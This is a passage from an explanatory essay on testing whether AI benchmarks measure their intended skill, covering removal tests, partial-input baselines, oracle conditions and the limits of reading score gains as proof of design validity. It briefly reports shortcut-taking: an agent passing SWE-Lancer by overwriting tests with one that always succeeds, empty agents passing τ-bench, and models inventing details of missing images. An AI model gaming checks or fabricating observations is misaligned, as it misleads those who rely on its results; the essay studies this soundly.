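They applied the rule to datasets in which a model answers questions about a passage. They listed 12 skills and, for each one, a way to remove the information that the skill relies on. To find out whether questions need grammar, for example, they deleted function words such as "the" and "of", or shuffled the words within each sentence. They trained BERT-large, a strong language model of the time, on the original questions from each of ten datasets and then tested it on the altered ones.

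On average, BERT kept 89.2% of its original score when given only the content words, and 78.5% when the words in each sentence were in random order. Most of the questions it could answer therefore seemed to need little grammar.

These averages include lucky guesses. On the five multiple-choice datasets, BERT kept about 59% of its score when it saw only the answer options. But the averages understate how well a model could do without grammar, because BERT had not been trained on damaged text. When Sugawara and colleagues trained it on shuffled sentences as well, it kept 91.8% of its score instead of 78.5%.

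A harsher test replaced every word with a numbered tag that gave only its part of speech, such as "noun27", and trained BERT on the resulting text. A model can then match patterns between question and passage but can't know what any word means. HotpotQA questions require combining facts from several paragraphs. BERT's scores on them, which measure how much its answer overlaps with the correct one, depended on whether the passage also included irrelevant paragraphs.

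| HotpotQA version | Ordinary words | Tags only | Share of score kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| With distracting paragraphs | 63.6 | 16.8 | 26% |
| Without distracting paragraphs | 76.3 | 56.4 | 74% |

The distracting paragraphs lowered BERT's score by 13 points when it could read the words and by 40 points when it could only match patterns. A designer would hope for an intended obstacle to lower scores most for a solver that lacks the skill, as happened here.

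The rule works only if the removal is complete. If the customer's first message mentions a conference in Lisbon on the 15th, an assistant could reasonably work out the date without an answer. Sugawara and colleagues checked for this by hand on 40 questions. Readers could often guess the deleted function words, but never needed them to answer.

The same check showed why designers can't rely on their own reading to find shortcuts. When the words of the whole passage were shuffled, people could find a reason for the answer in only 30% of a sample of 20 English exam questions, while BERT answered 75% correctly. The sample was small, but the gap suggests that BERT was using patterns in the answer options that people don't notice.

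### Why a failed attempt proves little

Even one solver passing without the removed information proves that a shortcut exists, but a solver that fails may have missed a shortcut that another model could find. A small drop in score after the removal is therefore stronger evidence against a benchmark than a large drop is in its favor.

*Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines* (Feng, Wallace and Boyd-Graber, 2019) shows how badly the failure of a partial-input baseline, a model trained and tested on only part of each task, can mislead. The paper uses SNLI, a dataset of sentence pairs in which a model must decide whether a premise, taken from a photo caption, entails a hypothesis, contradicts it or does neither. A baseline that sees only the hypothesis should do no better than chance, but on SNLI it does far better because the people who wrote the hypotheses fell into habits that reveal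 the label.

Feng and colleagues then built a trivially easy version of the dataset that any such baseline would still fail. They added one code word to each premise and another to each hypothesis, and the two words together gave the label.

| | B in hypothesis | D in hypothesis | F in hypothesis |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A in premise** | Entailment | Neutral | Contradiction |
| **C in premise** | Contradiction | Entailment | Neutral |
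| **E in premise** | Neutral | Contradiction | Entailment |

Every row and every column contains each label once, so neither code word alone gives any information about the answer, but a model given both can score 100% without understanding any sentence.

Feng and colleagues found a milder form of the problem in the real dataset. A hypothesis-only model labelled 70.1% of the examples correctly, and researchers had been using "hard" to describe the examples that such models get wrong. When they also gave the model the last noun of the premise, its accuracy rose to 74.6%, which means it solved 15% of the "hard" examples. In one of these, the hypothesis was "The young boy is crying" and the added noun was "camera". Children near a camera are usually smiling in the training data, so the model correctly chose contradiction. The noun carries some real information about the scene, but the model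 solved these examples without seeing the rest of the premise.

The airline benchmark could pass a removal test in the same misleading way. If every request leaves out the date, scores fall to zero when testers stop the customer from replying, even though an assistant can pass the full version by always asking "Which day?"

### A model that can ignore the material may still use it

A successful removal test is evidence about the task, though people often read it as evidence about the model. Srikanth and Rudinger (2022) objected to that inference in *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't*. A model trained on examples that contain give-away clues may still learn to use the context.

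To test this, they took examples that a simple model could label from superficial clues and rewrote the context so that the correct label changed. In one example, the hypothesis is that a girl is riding her ox in a desert. The original premise has her walking the ox through a green field, and the edited one has her riding it across the Sahara. A model that relied only on the hypothesis would still give the old label, which is now wrong.

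A model trained on the full, flawed dataset labelled most of the 600 edited examples correctly. Its accuracy was between 75% and 90% for seven of the eight kinds of label change, but only 42% when the label changed from neutral to entailment. So the model usually used the context, but not reliably enough to dismiss the worry about shortcuts.

The two results fit together. A benchmark with shortcuts can't certify that a model has the skill, even if the model does have it.

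### The rule doesn't reach unsolved tasks

The first half of the rule, f(x) = y, restricts it to tasks the model originally passes, which are few in a hard tier. Suppose a model passes 12 of the tier's 100 tasks, and still passes 3 of those 12 after testers remove the key material. The testers have found three tasks with shortcuts but learned nothing about the 88 that the model originally failed. Some of those may demand the intended capability, some may have overly strict tests, and some may have a shortcut that no model has found yet.

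Sugawara and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't be used to draw conclusions about unsolved questions and assumes a model that already does reasonably well. In the example, the tier's score falls by three quarters, from 12% to 3%, which would look good on a chart even though the test covered only 12 of the 100 tasks. Builders of a hard tier should therefore run removal tests with the strongest solvers available, repeat them as new models solve more of the tasks, and report how many tasks the test covered.

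### Agents that do nothing

For agent benchmarks, the most extreme removal is to take away all of the agent's abilities. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) tested τ-bench, the predecessor of τ²-bench, with an agent that returned only empty responses. It passed 6% of the retail tasks and 38% of the airline tasks, on which an agent running GPT-4o had scored 35%.

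The empty agent passed tasks that are deliberately impossible, such as changing a ticket that the airline's rules don't allow anyone to change. The scoring rule counts an attempt as a success if the database is unchanged at the end. These tasks are useful because a careless agent will make the forbidden change and fail. But an agent that looked up the rules and refused gets the same score as one that did nothing.

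The empty agent failed every task that required a change, and the GPT-4o agent may have passed many of those while breaking the rules on others, so the GPT-4o agent wasn't necessarily worse than useless. Designers could distinguish the two agents by reporting results on possible and impossible tasks separately, or by requiring the agent to tell the customer why it can't make the change.

Zhu and colleagues used such cases to write the Agentic Benchmark Checklist. One of its main criteria, task validity, is that an agent should be able to solve a task if and only if it has the capability being tested. Running a known correct solution checks whether a capable agent could pass, and running trivial agents checks whether an agent could pass without the capability. They applied the checklist to ten popular benchmarks and found flaws in task validity in seven.

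Before release, benchmark builders can also test trivial strategies other than doing nothing, with almost no effort. In a few τ-bench tasks, the checker searches the agent's reply for a piece of text from the database, so an agent that prints the whole database passes. In SWE-Lancer, a benchmark of freelance programming jobs, an agent could score 100% without doing any of the work by overwriting the test files with a test that always succeeds.

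### Removing the image

Removal tests are now common for benchmarks that combine text with images or video. Testers delete the image, ask the same question and compare the scores. The results vary widely.

*Humanity's Sixth Sense* (Guo, Gu and colleagues, 2026) introduces 522 questions about things people infer at a glance, such as whether a car would fit between two parked ones. *KMMMU* (2026) is a Korean benchmark of questions from many academic disciplines. *Mirage* (Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues, 2026) tested six established benchmarks, including MMMU-Pro (academic subjects), MedXpertQA-MM (medicine) and MicroVQA (microscopy).

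| Benchmark | Model | With images | Without images | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Sixth Sense | GPT-6 Astra | 53.6% | 6.6% | 12% |
| KMMMU | Gemini 3 Flash | 45.2% | 20.4% | 45% |
| KMMMU | GPT-5 mini | 21.3% | 9.8% | 46% |
| MMMU-Pro | GPT-5.1 | 76.0% | 47.9% | 63% |
| MedXpertQA-MM | GPT-5.1 | 65.5% | 43.9% | 67% |
| MicroVQA | GPT-5.1 | 61.5% | 43.8% | 71% |

Asadi and colleagues found that four leading models kept an average of 70% to 80% of their accuracy across six benchmarks when the images were removed. MMMU-Pro did badly on this test even though its builders had already removed questions that text-only models could answer. The models rarely mentioned that an image was missing, and instead described details of images that didn't exist and reasoned from them.

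Some of the difference between benchmarks comes from guessing. Humanity's Sixth Sense requires written answers, while the three benchmarks in the lower half of the table are multiple-choice. Ye, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Same Reward, Different Skills*, correct for this with a ratio they call blind retention:

blind retention = (accuracy without images − chance) / (accuracy with images − chance)

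Asadi and colleagues describe the MMMU-Pro questions as having four options, so chance is 25%. Subtracting chance from both of GPT-5.1's scores lowers its retention from 63% to 45% (22.9/51). The correction can also separate benchmarks with similar uncorrected retention. A small model kept 83% of its accuracy on BLINK, a test of visual perception, and 85% on the multiple-choice part of MathVerse, a test of mathematics with diagrams. After correction, the figures were 27% and 66%. On BLINK the model was not far above chance even with the images, so most of the accuracy it kept came from guessing.

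Repeated runs help identify lucky passes on individual tasks. Without the images, GPT-6 Astra scored 6.6% on Humanity's Sixth Sense, equivalent to about 34 of the 522 tasks, but it passed only 4 on all three attempts.

When they remove an image, many benchmark builders tell the model that it is missing and ask the model to guess. Asadi and colleagues found that GPT-5.1 mostly scored lower with this instruction than when they left the image out without saying so. A benchmark that passes the test with the instruction may therefore fail without it.

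Expert judgement that a question requires an image doesn't guarantee that a model needs the image to answer it. *The Illusion of Readiness in Health AI* (2025) used 175 medical questions that clinicians agreed were impossible to answer without the image. Models that saw only the text still scored well above the chance level of 20%.

#### Training a model to find shortcuts

A model that hasn't seen a benchmark's questions may miss patterns that it could easily learn. *Benchmark Designers Should "Train on the Test Set"* (Brown, Yang and colleagues, 2025) proposes that builders look for these patterns before release. They split the benchmark into five parts, train a text-only model on the questions and answers in four, and test it on the fifth. They repeat this until they have tested every part.

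Before training, their model scored 25.5% on the multiple-choice questions in VSI-Bench, a test of spatial understanding from video, and 24.2% on MMStar, a benchmark whose builders chose questions that need the image. An ordinary removal test would give similar results for the two. After training, the model scored 39.1% on the VSI-Bench questions and 29.5% on MMStar. VSI-Bench generates its questions from templates, which creates patterns a model can learn. For example, the answer to more than half of its counting questions is "2".

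Training added almost nothing on MMMU, the benchmark from which MMMU-Pro was made, although GPT-4o could answer 52.3% of the multiple-choice questions without images. Brown and colleagues attribute that score mainly to knowledge from GPT-4o's original training. Rebalancing can fix a lopsided set of answers, but a benchmark's builder needs to replace questions that a model can answer from memory.

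#### Deleting the questions that models pass without images

One remedy is to delete every question that a model answers correctly without the image. Asadi and colleagues removed any question that at least one of three models got right this way, and lost about three quarters of each of three benchmarks. Lucky guesses could account for much of that loss. If every question needed its image and three models guessed independently among four options, at least one model would still answer about 58% of the questions correctly (1 − 0.75³).

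Deleting questions this way also skews the set of questions that remain. On the remaining MicroVQA questions, GPT-5.1 scored 15.4% with the images, below the 20% expected from random guessing among five options. The deletions probably left many questions whose wording points to a wrong answer. Asadi and colleagues therefore advise using the cleaned benchmarks only to compare the models used in the cleaning.

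Brown and colleagues used hand-written filters to remove 54% of the questions in VSI-Bench. As a useful check, they also deleted the same number at random. For a model trained on similar questions, the gap between its scores with and without video grew from 12.4 to 16.7 points after filtering but stayed at 12.4 after random deletion. The filters also changed the mix of difficulty tiers. They removed 85.7% of the medium questions about relative direction and 2.3% of the easy ones, so scores on the original and filtered versions aren't comparable.

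Changing the image can be more informative than deleting it. Ye and colleagues made pairs of plots that share a question, such as the x-coordinate of the lowest point, but have different answers. A pair counts as correct only if the model answers the question correctly for both plots. A model that ignores the plots and gives the same answer twice therefore fails the pair, even if that answer is right for one of them.

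### Removing the code repository

In a coding benchmark such as SWE-bench Verified, an agent should have to explore the repository to find the fault. *The SWE-Bench Illusion* (2025) gave models only the written issue and asked which file contained the bug. The best accuracy was 76%. Some of the correct answers may be fair inferences, because issues often quote error messages or name functions that point to a file.

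In *Schrödinger's Code Repository*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026) looked for more specific knowledge. They gave models a task's identification number and a little of the issue, then revealed more of the issue in each round without showing the code. Human experts recorded anything a model produced about the real fix that wasn't yet in the prompt. Each model showed such knowledge on more than 65% of the tasks. On more than 18%, it could reproduce details of the actual code change or the tests, which are much harder to guess.

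This still doesn't show how much the knowledge raises scores, since an agent that remembers a fix might have worked it out anyway. Chen and colleagues therefore also ran agents on disguised repositories. They reworded the issue, renamed files and functions, reordered the code within files and rewrote the code around the bug, while keeping the program's behaviour the same. The share of tasks that agents solved on the first attempt fell by 6.0 to 14.4 points, depending on the model. Renaming lowered it more than any other single change.

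To check whether the disguise lowered scores simply by making code harder to read, Chen and colleagues also applied it to tasks from after the models' release, which the models could not have memorised. The agents needed more steps on these tasks but succeeded about as often. The lower scores on SWE-bench Verified therefore seem to come mostly from the loss of familiar cues.

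## Removing the obstacle a task is meant to pose

Information-removal tests reveal little about the tasks a model fails, which make up most of a hard benchmark. Simplification experiments target those failures.

### The procedure

Before seeing any results, researchers name the obstacle that is supposed to make the tasks hard. They then build a version of each task without it and keep everything else the same, including the model, the harness, the limits on steps and tokens, and the scoring rule. They run both versions, preferably several times, and report the gain, which is the simplified score minus the full score. They can also report how many tasks went from fail to pass and how many went from pass to fail. A gain of 10 points on 100 tasks could come from 10 new passes, or from 30 new passes and 20 new failures. The second pattern would suggest that results vary a lot by chance, or that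 the simplification made some tasks harder.

The gain from removing one obstacle depends on which others remain. In the 100 attempts at the Lisbon task, the assistant asked for the date in 75 and passed 30 of those. It failed the 25 in which it didn't ask. If the request named the 14th and those 25 attempts went as well as the others, 10 of them would pass and the score would rise from 30% to 40%. The other 15 would still fail because of the broken tool, the long policy or the strict checker. With a working tool, naming the date would raise the score from 50% to 67%.

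Researchers can remove an obstacle by deleting the component that creates it. In the airline benchmark, they could replace the simulated customer with a complete written order. They can also keep the task unchanged but give the solver information it would normally have to find, which is called an oracle condition. The customer's request would still omit the date, but an attached note would supply it. If the designers made the hard version from an easier task, researchers can also use the easier task, in which the customer gave the date from the start.

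These methods can give different scores. Deleting the customer also removes any mistakes the customer makes. Attaching a note keeps the customer, but the assistant may overlook the note. Using the original task avoids both problems, but it also removes any side effects of making the task harder, such as a second Lisbon booking that the designers added to create confusion. Comparing scores on the oracle condition and the original task gives a rough measure of those side effects.

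### Supplying the missing facts in AppWorld-UL

In *AppWorld-UL*, Chen, Trivedi and colleagues (2026) made this comparison for agents that have to consult their users. They started from AppWorld, where an agent runs errands in nine simulated apps, including versions of Amazon and Spotify. They altered 34 scenarios, each a template for several similar tasks, by hand so that the agent would need to ask the user something. Each alteration took about six hours to design, build and check.

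Some of the altered tasks are underspecified. For example, the user asks the agent to email a friend a saved workout note, but there are two such notes. Others are infeasible as stated, such as forwarding an announcement to an email address that doesn't exist. In a third group, the user asks the agent to check back under certain conditions, such as when a payment doesn't match the price of an order. The benchmark has 516 tasks, with 102 of each kind and 210 that combine two or three.

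For each task, Chen and colleagues wrote down the missing facts as question-answer pairs. A language model plays the user and gives an answer only when the agent asks a matching question. The researchers reviewed 312 of the model's replies and found 4 errors, so the simulated user's mistakes are unlikely to explain many of the agent's failures.

They tested GPT-5.5 under three conditions: with this user, with a user who refused to give any of the facts, and with all the question-and-answer pairs in the prompt. They compared the results with the score on the original AppWorld tasks.

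| Condition | Tasks completed | Scenarios with every task completed |
|---|---|---|
| User refuses to answer | 12.8% | 2.3% |
| Normal | 41.8% | 23.5% |
| Facts supplied | 78.1% | 58.3% |
| Original tasks | 85.3% | 70.6% |

The refusing user tests whether the agent can manage without the facts, and the low score shows that it rarely can. The alterations lowered GPT-5.5's score by 43.5 points compared with the original tasks, and supplying the facts recovered 36.3 of those points, or 83%. On the stricter measure, which requires the agent to complete every task in a scenario, supplying the facts recovered 34.8 of the 47.1 points lost, or 74%.

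The 36.3-point gain comes from removing more than the need to ask. The pair for the bad email address begins by stating that the address doesn't exist, so the agent doesn't have to discover the problem. Chen and colleagues found that agents sometimes missed such problems, sometimes noticed them but invented an answer, and sometimes asked a question too vague to be useful. The oracle condition removes all three chances to fail. That suits a benchmark of how well agents consult their users, but the gain can't show whether agents are worst at noticing problems, deciding to ask, or asking clearly.

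Chen and colleagues give two explanations for the remaining 7.2 points. One is that the alterations added work beyond the need to ask. In one task, they moved the user's liked songs into a playlist called "favorite", so the agent has to find the playlist even after it learns where the songs are. The other is that the oracle condition splits the information between the instruction and the list of questions and answers, which makes the information harder to combine.

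The results for different tasks fit both explanations. With the facts supplied, GPT-5.5 completed about 80% of the tasks with one kind of alteration and 75.2% of those with several. Each extra alteration can add steps, but it also moves another fact out of the instruction. Writing the facts into the instruction would help to distinguish the two explanations, because the extra steps would remain but the facts would no longer be separate from the instruction. Some of the 7.2 points may also be due to chance. The original score comes from only 34 scenarios with three tasks each, so its standard error is at least 3.5 points if the tasks are independent.

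### A stricter scoring rule in the normal condition

The scoring rule differed across these conditions. In the normal condition, the agent has to reach the goal and ask every needed question. Chen and colleagues write that they counted only goal completion when the user refused or the facts were supplied, although the supplied-facts column in their detailed results is labeled with the stricter measure. An agent that guesses the right workout note without asking would fail in the normal condition despite sending the correct email. Part of the gain could therefore come from the more lenient rule.

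Agents reportedly asked 100% of the needed questions on the tasks where they reached the goal. If so, the stricter rule removed no passes and did not affect the gain. But GPT-5.5 failed to ask in about half of the underspecified tasks, and it completed 24.5% of such tasks when the user refused to answer, so some of its guesses in the normal condition should have succeeded too.

Suppose, pessimistically, that the stricter rule failed GPT-5.5 on 12.8% of the benchmark's tasks, the same share it could complete with a refusing user. Its normal score for goal completion would then be 54.6%, and the gain would be 23.5 points instead of 36.3. That is still a large gain, but reporting goal completion alone for every condition would be an easy way to remove the doubt.

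### Where the gain is largest

The gains differ greatly between the kinds of task, and so does the share of needed questions that GPT-5.5 asked in the normal condition.

| Kind of task | Needed questions asked | Normal | User refuses | Facts supplied | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Infeasible | 80.4% | 61.8% | 8.8% | 80.4% | 18.6 |
| Confirmation | 75.1% | 58.8% | 22.6% | 76.5% | 17.7 |
| Underspecified | 51.0% | 38.2% | 24.5% | 83.3% | 45.1 |
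| Combined | 56.5% | 25.7% | 4.3% | 75.2% | 49.5 |

The best and worst scores are 36 points apart in the normal condition but only 8 points apart when the agent has the facts. So most of the difference in difficulty between the kinds of task comes from getting the facts.

The gain is also largest where the agent asked the fewest questions, as we would expect if the designers' account is right. Infeasible and underspecified tasks need one question each, so we can calculate GPT-5.5's success rate after asking it, which is 77% on infeasible tasks and 75% on underspecified ones. Since these rates are nearly equal, underspecified tasks are harder mainly because the agent asks less often. It probably asks less often because nothing alerts it to a second workout note, whereas a bad email address produces an error message.

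The test with the refusing user shows why results should be reported separately for each kind of task. An agent choosing between two notes will be right half the time by luck, but it is unlikely to guess a replacement email address. The overall score of 12.8% hides this difference.

### Taking away the user in τ²-bench

The telecom tasks in τ²-bench, the customer service benchmark from 2025, allow an experiment in which the user disappears altogether. A simulated customer has a phone that doesn't work properly. The agent can look up the account, but only the customer can operate the phone, so the agent has to give instructions such as turning off airplane mode. Barres, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *τ²-Bench*, compared three modes on 114 of these tasks, with four runs per task:

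- In the normal mode, the agent and the customer work together.
- In the mode without a user, the agent receives a written summary of the problem and operates the phone itself.
- In the mode with the plan supplied, the agent receives the correct sequence of actions but still has to guide the customer through some of them.

Removing the user raised GPT-4.1's pass rate by 18 points, from 34% to roughly 52%, and o4-mini's by 25 points, from 42% to roughly 67%. The plan also helped both models, o4-mini more than GPT-4.1.

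The mode without a user changes more than the need to communicate. It gives the agent a written summary that includes the criteria for success, which the agent would otherwise have to work out. It also removes the customer's mistakes. Reviewers found that these made the task impossible in 3 of 50 telecom conversations, which could account for a few of the lost points. Barres and colleagues could have measured the effect of the summary by also giving it to the agent in the normal mode.

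The gap between the normal and no-user modes was 30 to 40 points on short tasks but less than 20 on long ones. Barres and colleagues take this as a hint that communication is not the only bottleneck, and the fall in no-user scores on longer tasks supports that reading. The smaller gap doesn't show that communication matters less on long tasks, because normal scores were close to zero on tasks with more than seven actions, and the gap can't be larger than the no-user score. Suppose removing the user raises a score from 50% to 85% on short tasks and from 2% to 15% on long ones. The gain falls from 35 points to 13, but in log-odds it rises from 1.7 to 2.2.

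Barres and colleagues also tried a policy document with more detailed workflows for each type of problem. It helped slightly in the normal mode and in the mode without a user, but it lowered both models' scores when they were given the plan. The researchers suspect that the extra instructions confused the models. Whatever the cause, a score in an oracle condition isn't necessarily the best a model can do without the obstacle, because the way researchers supply the help can create new difficulty.

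The paper reports that scores fall on tasks with more actions or more problems to fix, and claims that these results "validate that our domain design and task creation process" offer a natural way to make tasks more complex. The results show that the designers can make harder tasks, but longer tasks could be harder for many reasons. A gain from removing the user wouldn't show why the tasks are hard either, since almost any help can raise a score.

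The experiment would also be less informative with newer models. The Aggregate Digest, a newsletter, lists a score of 98.5 on a version of the benchmark. A model with that score could gain at most 1.5 points from any simplification.

### Supplying the documents in a search benchmark

For agents that do research on the web, the intended obstacle is usually finding the evidence. BrowseComp, a 2025 benchmark, has 1,266 questions with short answers that are hard to find online. Researchers can't remove the obstacle by giving the agent the evidence, because the benchmark doesn't record which pages contain it. *BrowseComp-Plus* (Chen, Ma and colleagues, 2025) provides supporting pages for 830 of the questions. Student annotators checked that these pages supported every clue and the whole answer. The paper also adds misleading pages on similar subjects, making a fixed collection of 100,195 documents.

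They could then test the same model with different amounts of help. The table gives GPT-4.1's accuracy.

| What the model has | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Keyword search, with the start of each document | 14.6% |
| A stronger search tool, with the start of each document | 35.4% |
| The stronger tool, and the option of opening whole documents | 43.6% |
| All the supporting documents | 93.5% |

Supplying the documents raised accuracy by 58 points over the stronger search tool. But the normal search results contained only the first 512 tokens of each document, and some answers appear later. The gain was 50 points over search when the model could also open whole documents, which is the fairer estimate. That gain still reflects several skills, because an agent that receives only supporting documents doesn't have to think of search terms, reject misleading pages or decide when to stop looking. Mixing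 the supporting documents with some misleading ones would show how much of the difficulty comes from telling them apart.

The 93.5% also applies only to the 830 questions that Chen, Ma and colleagues kept. They dropped the others because they couldn't find or download enough evidence, or because the question had some other problem. A missing document therefore can't explain a failure, and annotators who reviewed every question that GPT-4.1 missed when given the documents concluded that the documents did contain the answer. The full set of BrowseComp questions, however, may include some that no document answers. *CORE* (November 2026), a paper on research agents, still uses all 830 questions.

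The experiment helps explain why Qwen3-32B, an open model, does worse than GPT-4.1. With the stronger search tool, Qwen3-32B scored 10.4%, 25 points behind GPT-4.1. When given the documents, it scored 83.3%, only 10 points behind. In the search runs, it had searched less than once per question on average, while GPT-4.1 had searched almost nine times. Part of the remaining gap arose because the documents for 50 questions were too long for Qwen3-32B to read at once.

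### Pausing a game while the model thinks

Researchers can remove time pressure from a real-time video game by pausing it. *VideoGameBench* (Zhang, Griffiths and colleagues, 2025) tested models on ten games from the 1990s, including Doom II and Kirby's Dream Land. The models responded so slowly that the situation had often changed before they acted. In VideoGameBench Lite, the game pauses while the model chooses its next action. The best models completed 0.48% of the full benchmark and 1.6% of the Lite version.

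This apparent threefold improvement comes from averaging the Lite score over only three of the ten games, not from pausing. The two best models, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, each reached one checkpoint, 4.8% of the way through Kirby's Dream Land, both with and without pauses. That 4.8% averages to 0.48% over ten games and 1.6% over three.

Zhang and colleagues also estimated progress between checkpoints by hand. On the three shared games, Gemini 2.5 Pro's average rose from 2.03% to 2.15%, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's from 2.02% to 2.07%, and GPT-4o's from 1.22% to 1.99%. Llama 4 didn't improve. These figures, from one run per game, don't support the paper's statement that every model did "considerably better" with pauses. They do fit its other conclusion, that the models lacked skills the games require even without time pressure. For example, models lost track of where they had been and shot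 at enemies that were already dead.

*Gym-Anything-RT* (Aggarwal and Welleck, 2026) repeated the experiment with stronger models and better controls. AI agents built its 100 short games, such as one in which the player enters a code on a keyboard whose keys keep moving. The researchers could slow the clock as well as stop it, without changing the task. GPT-6 Astra, at its highest reasoning setting, passed 9% of the games at normal speed, 17% when they ran 4 times slower, 48% at 16 times slower, 57% at 64 times slower and 75% when the game paused.

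This gradual rise is better evidence than a single gain, because a quirk of the paused version couldn't explain the scores at the speeds in between. The effect of reasoning fits the same explanation. At normal speed, GPT-6 Astra scored about the same on its low (8%) and highest (9%) reasoning settings, since extra thinking uses up time. With the game paused, the highest setting scored 17 points more than the low one.

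Aggarwal and Welleck also made a version of each game that didn't require quick reactions. GPT-6 Astra passed 66% of these, a gain of 57 points, compared with 66 points from pausing the game. Pausing may have helped more because it also freezes moving scenes, which some of the altered games still contain. The smallest model, Qwen3.5-9B, passed none of the original games and 1% of the altered ones. As in VideoGameBench Lite, removing time pressure did little for a model that couldn't do the rest of the task.

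Pausing the game can also change which model ranks first. In *The World Won't Wait* (2026), GPT-6.1 Sol took about 19 seconds per response but beat a faster model in five of six types of game when the games paused. According to the paper, such scores may not predict performance when the game keeps moving.

Stopping the clock may loosen other limits too. AFK-Bench, a benchmark in *AutoPILOT* (2026), ends each game after 100 model calls or 2,000 seconds of game time, among other limits. Thinking counts as game time only when the clock is running. A model that thinks for 40 seconds per call would get at most 50 calls in real time, but it could use all 100 if the clock paused while it thought. Some of its gain from the pause could come from the extra calls.

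Live play has the opposite problem, because a slow network looks the same as a slow model. *OmniGameArena* (2026) pauses the game while the model responds, then runs it forward by the model's measured thinking time before the action takes effect. It leaves out models whose timings included network delays or queues, which would have made them seem slower than they were.

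## Why a higher score on the simplified version does not prove the design valid

When scores rise on a simplified version, designers are tempted to conclude that their benchmark is hard for the reason they intended. Written out, the argument has three steps:

1. The designers added a component to the tasks so that solving them would demand capability C.
2. Scores rise when researchers remove the component.
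3. Therefore the benchmark is difficult because it demands C.

Chen and colleagues reason this way in the AppWorld-UL paper. GPT-5.5 improved when it was given the missing facts, and they conclude that "interaction requirements account for most of the difficulty". They also ran a test with a user who refused to answer, so they have more evidence than the improvement alone.

In the airline benchmark, naming the 14th raises the score from 30% to 40%. The designers conclude that the benchmark is hard because it requires asking for missing information.

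The first step reports what the designers intended, which doesn't establish what the component requires. For example, an assistant that opens every conversation with "Which day?" will get the date without noticing that it is missing. Psychologists often rely on intentions too. *What do we manipulate when reminding people of (not) having control?* cites a review by Chester and Lasko of 348 experimental manipulations in a social psychology journal. For 48% of them, the researchers offered no pilot test, check or citation to show that the manipulation worked as intended.

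The second step is a measurement, which can mislead if the gain came from chance or if researchers changed something else along with the component.

The third step doesn't follow even if the first two are true. Suppose the assistant does have to ask for the missing date, and the 10-point gain is real. The assistant still scores only 40% when it has the date, so 60 of the 70 points it originally lost must have other causes, such as the broken tool and the strict checker.

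Research on noise has the same problem. In the Stroop task, people name the ink colour of a printed colour word, such as "red" in green ink. Psychologists use it to measure how well people suppress the urge to read the word. *On interpretation and task selection in studies on the effects of noise* points out that noise can worsen performance without weakening that suppression, because the task also depends on reading speed and on finding words in memory, and noise may affect either.

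### Removing a fault also raises scores

Removing almost any obstacle raises scores. Repairing the booking tool would raise the assistant's score from 30% to 50%, twice the gain from naming the date. By the same argument, the designers would have to conclude that their benchmark is hard because it requires coping with a broken tool.

The airline tasks in τ-bench had a similar problem. Princeton HAL's *Benchmark*, a leaderboard page for the original version, warns that 24 of the 50 tasks have known faults in their scoring or instructions. *SABER* (Cuadron, Yu and colleagues, 2025) describes a faulty task in which a customer's flight is delayed. The airline's policy allows a compensation certificate only after the agent changes or cancels the booking, and the customer wants neither. The answer key includes a $150 certificate anyway, so an agent that follows the policy fails.

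Princeton HAL also gives results for the other 26 tasks. The 13 agents listed average 44% on the full set and 62% on those 26, and the top score rises from 58.8% to 83.1%. The average gain of 18 points happens to match GPT-4.1's gain when researchers removed the user from the telecom tasks in τ²-bench. Some of the HAL gain may come from dropping tasks that were hard as well as faulty. But the size of the two gains does not show which came from removing faults and which from removing an intended obstacle.

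Repairing a single task can have a much larger effect. *Benchmarks as Software* reports that after a revision of Terminal-Bench, the average pass rate across all the agents tested rose from 5% to 80% on one programming task and from 5% to 69% on another.

Bayes' rule gives a sense of how little a gain should change a designer's mind. Suppose an intended obstacle would produce a gain 95% of the time, and an unintended one 90% of the time. A designer who was 50% confident that the obstacle worked as intended should, after seeing a gain, have a confidence of

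(0.50 × 0.95) / (0.50 × 0.95 + 0.50 × 0.90) = 0.51

A designer who was 80% confident that the design was valid before seeing the higher score would be 81% confident afterward. Nearly all of that confidence comes from what the designer already knew, such as how the team built the tasks.

Raising confidence that the design is valid from 50% to 90% would take about 40 independent results of this strength. Repeating the experiment with 40 models wouldn't provide independent results, because a fault that lowers one model's score usually lowers the others' too. A single result could raise confidence as much if an unintended obstacle would produce that result only 10% of the time.

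### What else the simplification removes

Even when the obstacle is the intended one, removing it may change other things that affect the score. *How do manipulation checks interfere with the inference of causal relationships?* gives the example of researchers who use a video to make people anxious and can check that it changed anxiety and nothing else. A benchmark designer would have to check whether the simplification also changed the length of the task, the scoring or the information available to the solver.

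For instance, naming the date in the request shortens the conversation. Suppose an assistant always asks when it should, but has a 2% chance at each step of making an error that fails the task. It would pass 67% of tasks that take 20 steps. If naming the date saves five steps, it would pass 74%. Since the assistant already asked whenever it should, the 7-point gain comes entirely from having fewer steps where it could make an error.

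Matching the number of steps doesn't fully solve this, because some steps are riskier than others. Cuadron and colleagues compared agents' actions on τ-bench with those in successful attempts. On the airline tasks, each extra or missing action that changed the database cut Claude Sonnet 4's odds of success by 96%, compared with 19% for one that only looked something up. Much of this difference arises because τ-bench checks the final state of the database. Still, a simplification that removes one booking change could raise an agent's score more than one that removes several look-ups.

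An oracle condition can also give the agent more than the user's answer to a question. In one AppWorld-UL task, the user forgot to send an announcement to a coworker, and the agent has to find the coworkers who didn't receive it and ask which one the user meant. The stored facts for this task include the names and email addresses of five coworkers, with the right one identified. An agent with those facts no longer has to work out who didn't receive the announcement. In a task about setting an alarm, the facts include the day and time of the user's flight, which the agent would otherwise have to look up. Part of the gain on such tasks comes from skipping a search, which has little to do with consulting the user.

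The scoring rule may change as well. A more lenient rule for the simplified version inflates the gain, as may have happened in AppWorld-UL, but a stricter rule can hide a gain. On one revised Terminal-Bench task, the pass rate fell from 53.3% to 36.7% because the new checker rejected wrong outputs that the original had accepted. If researchers had also removed a real obstacle from that task, the two effects might have cancelled out.

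### Interpreting the size of a gain

The size of a gain depends heavily on the starting score, so a large gain is not necessarily stronger evidence than a small one. If naming the date lowered every task's difficulty by one unit on the log-odds scale used in item response models, three models with different scores on the full version would gain very different numbers of points.

| Full version | Simplified version | Gain |
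|---|---|---|
| 5% | 12.5% | 7.5 points |
| 50% | 73% | 23 points |
| 90% | 96% | 6 points |

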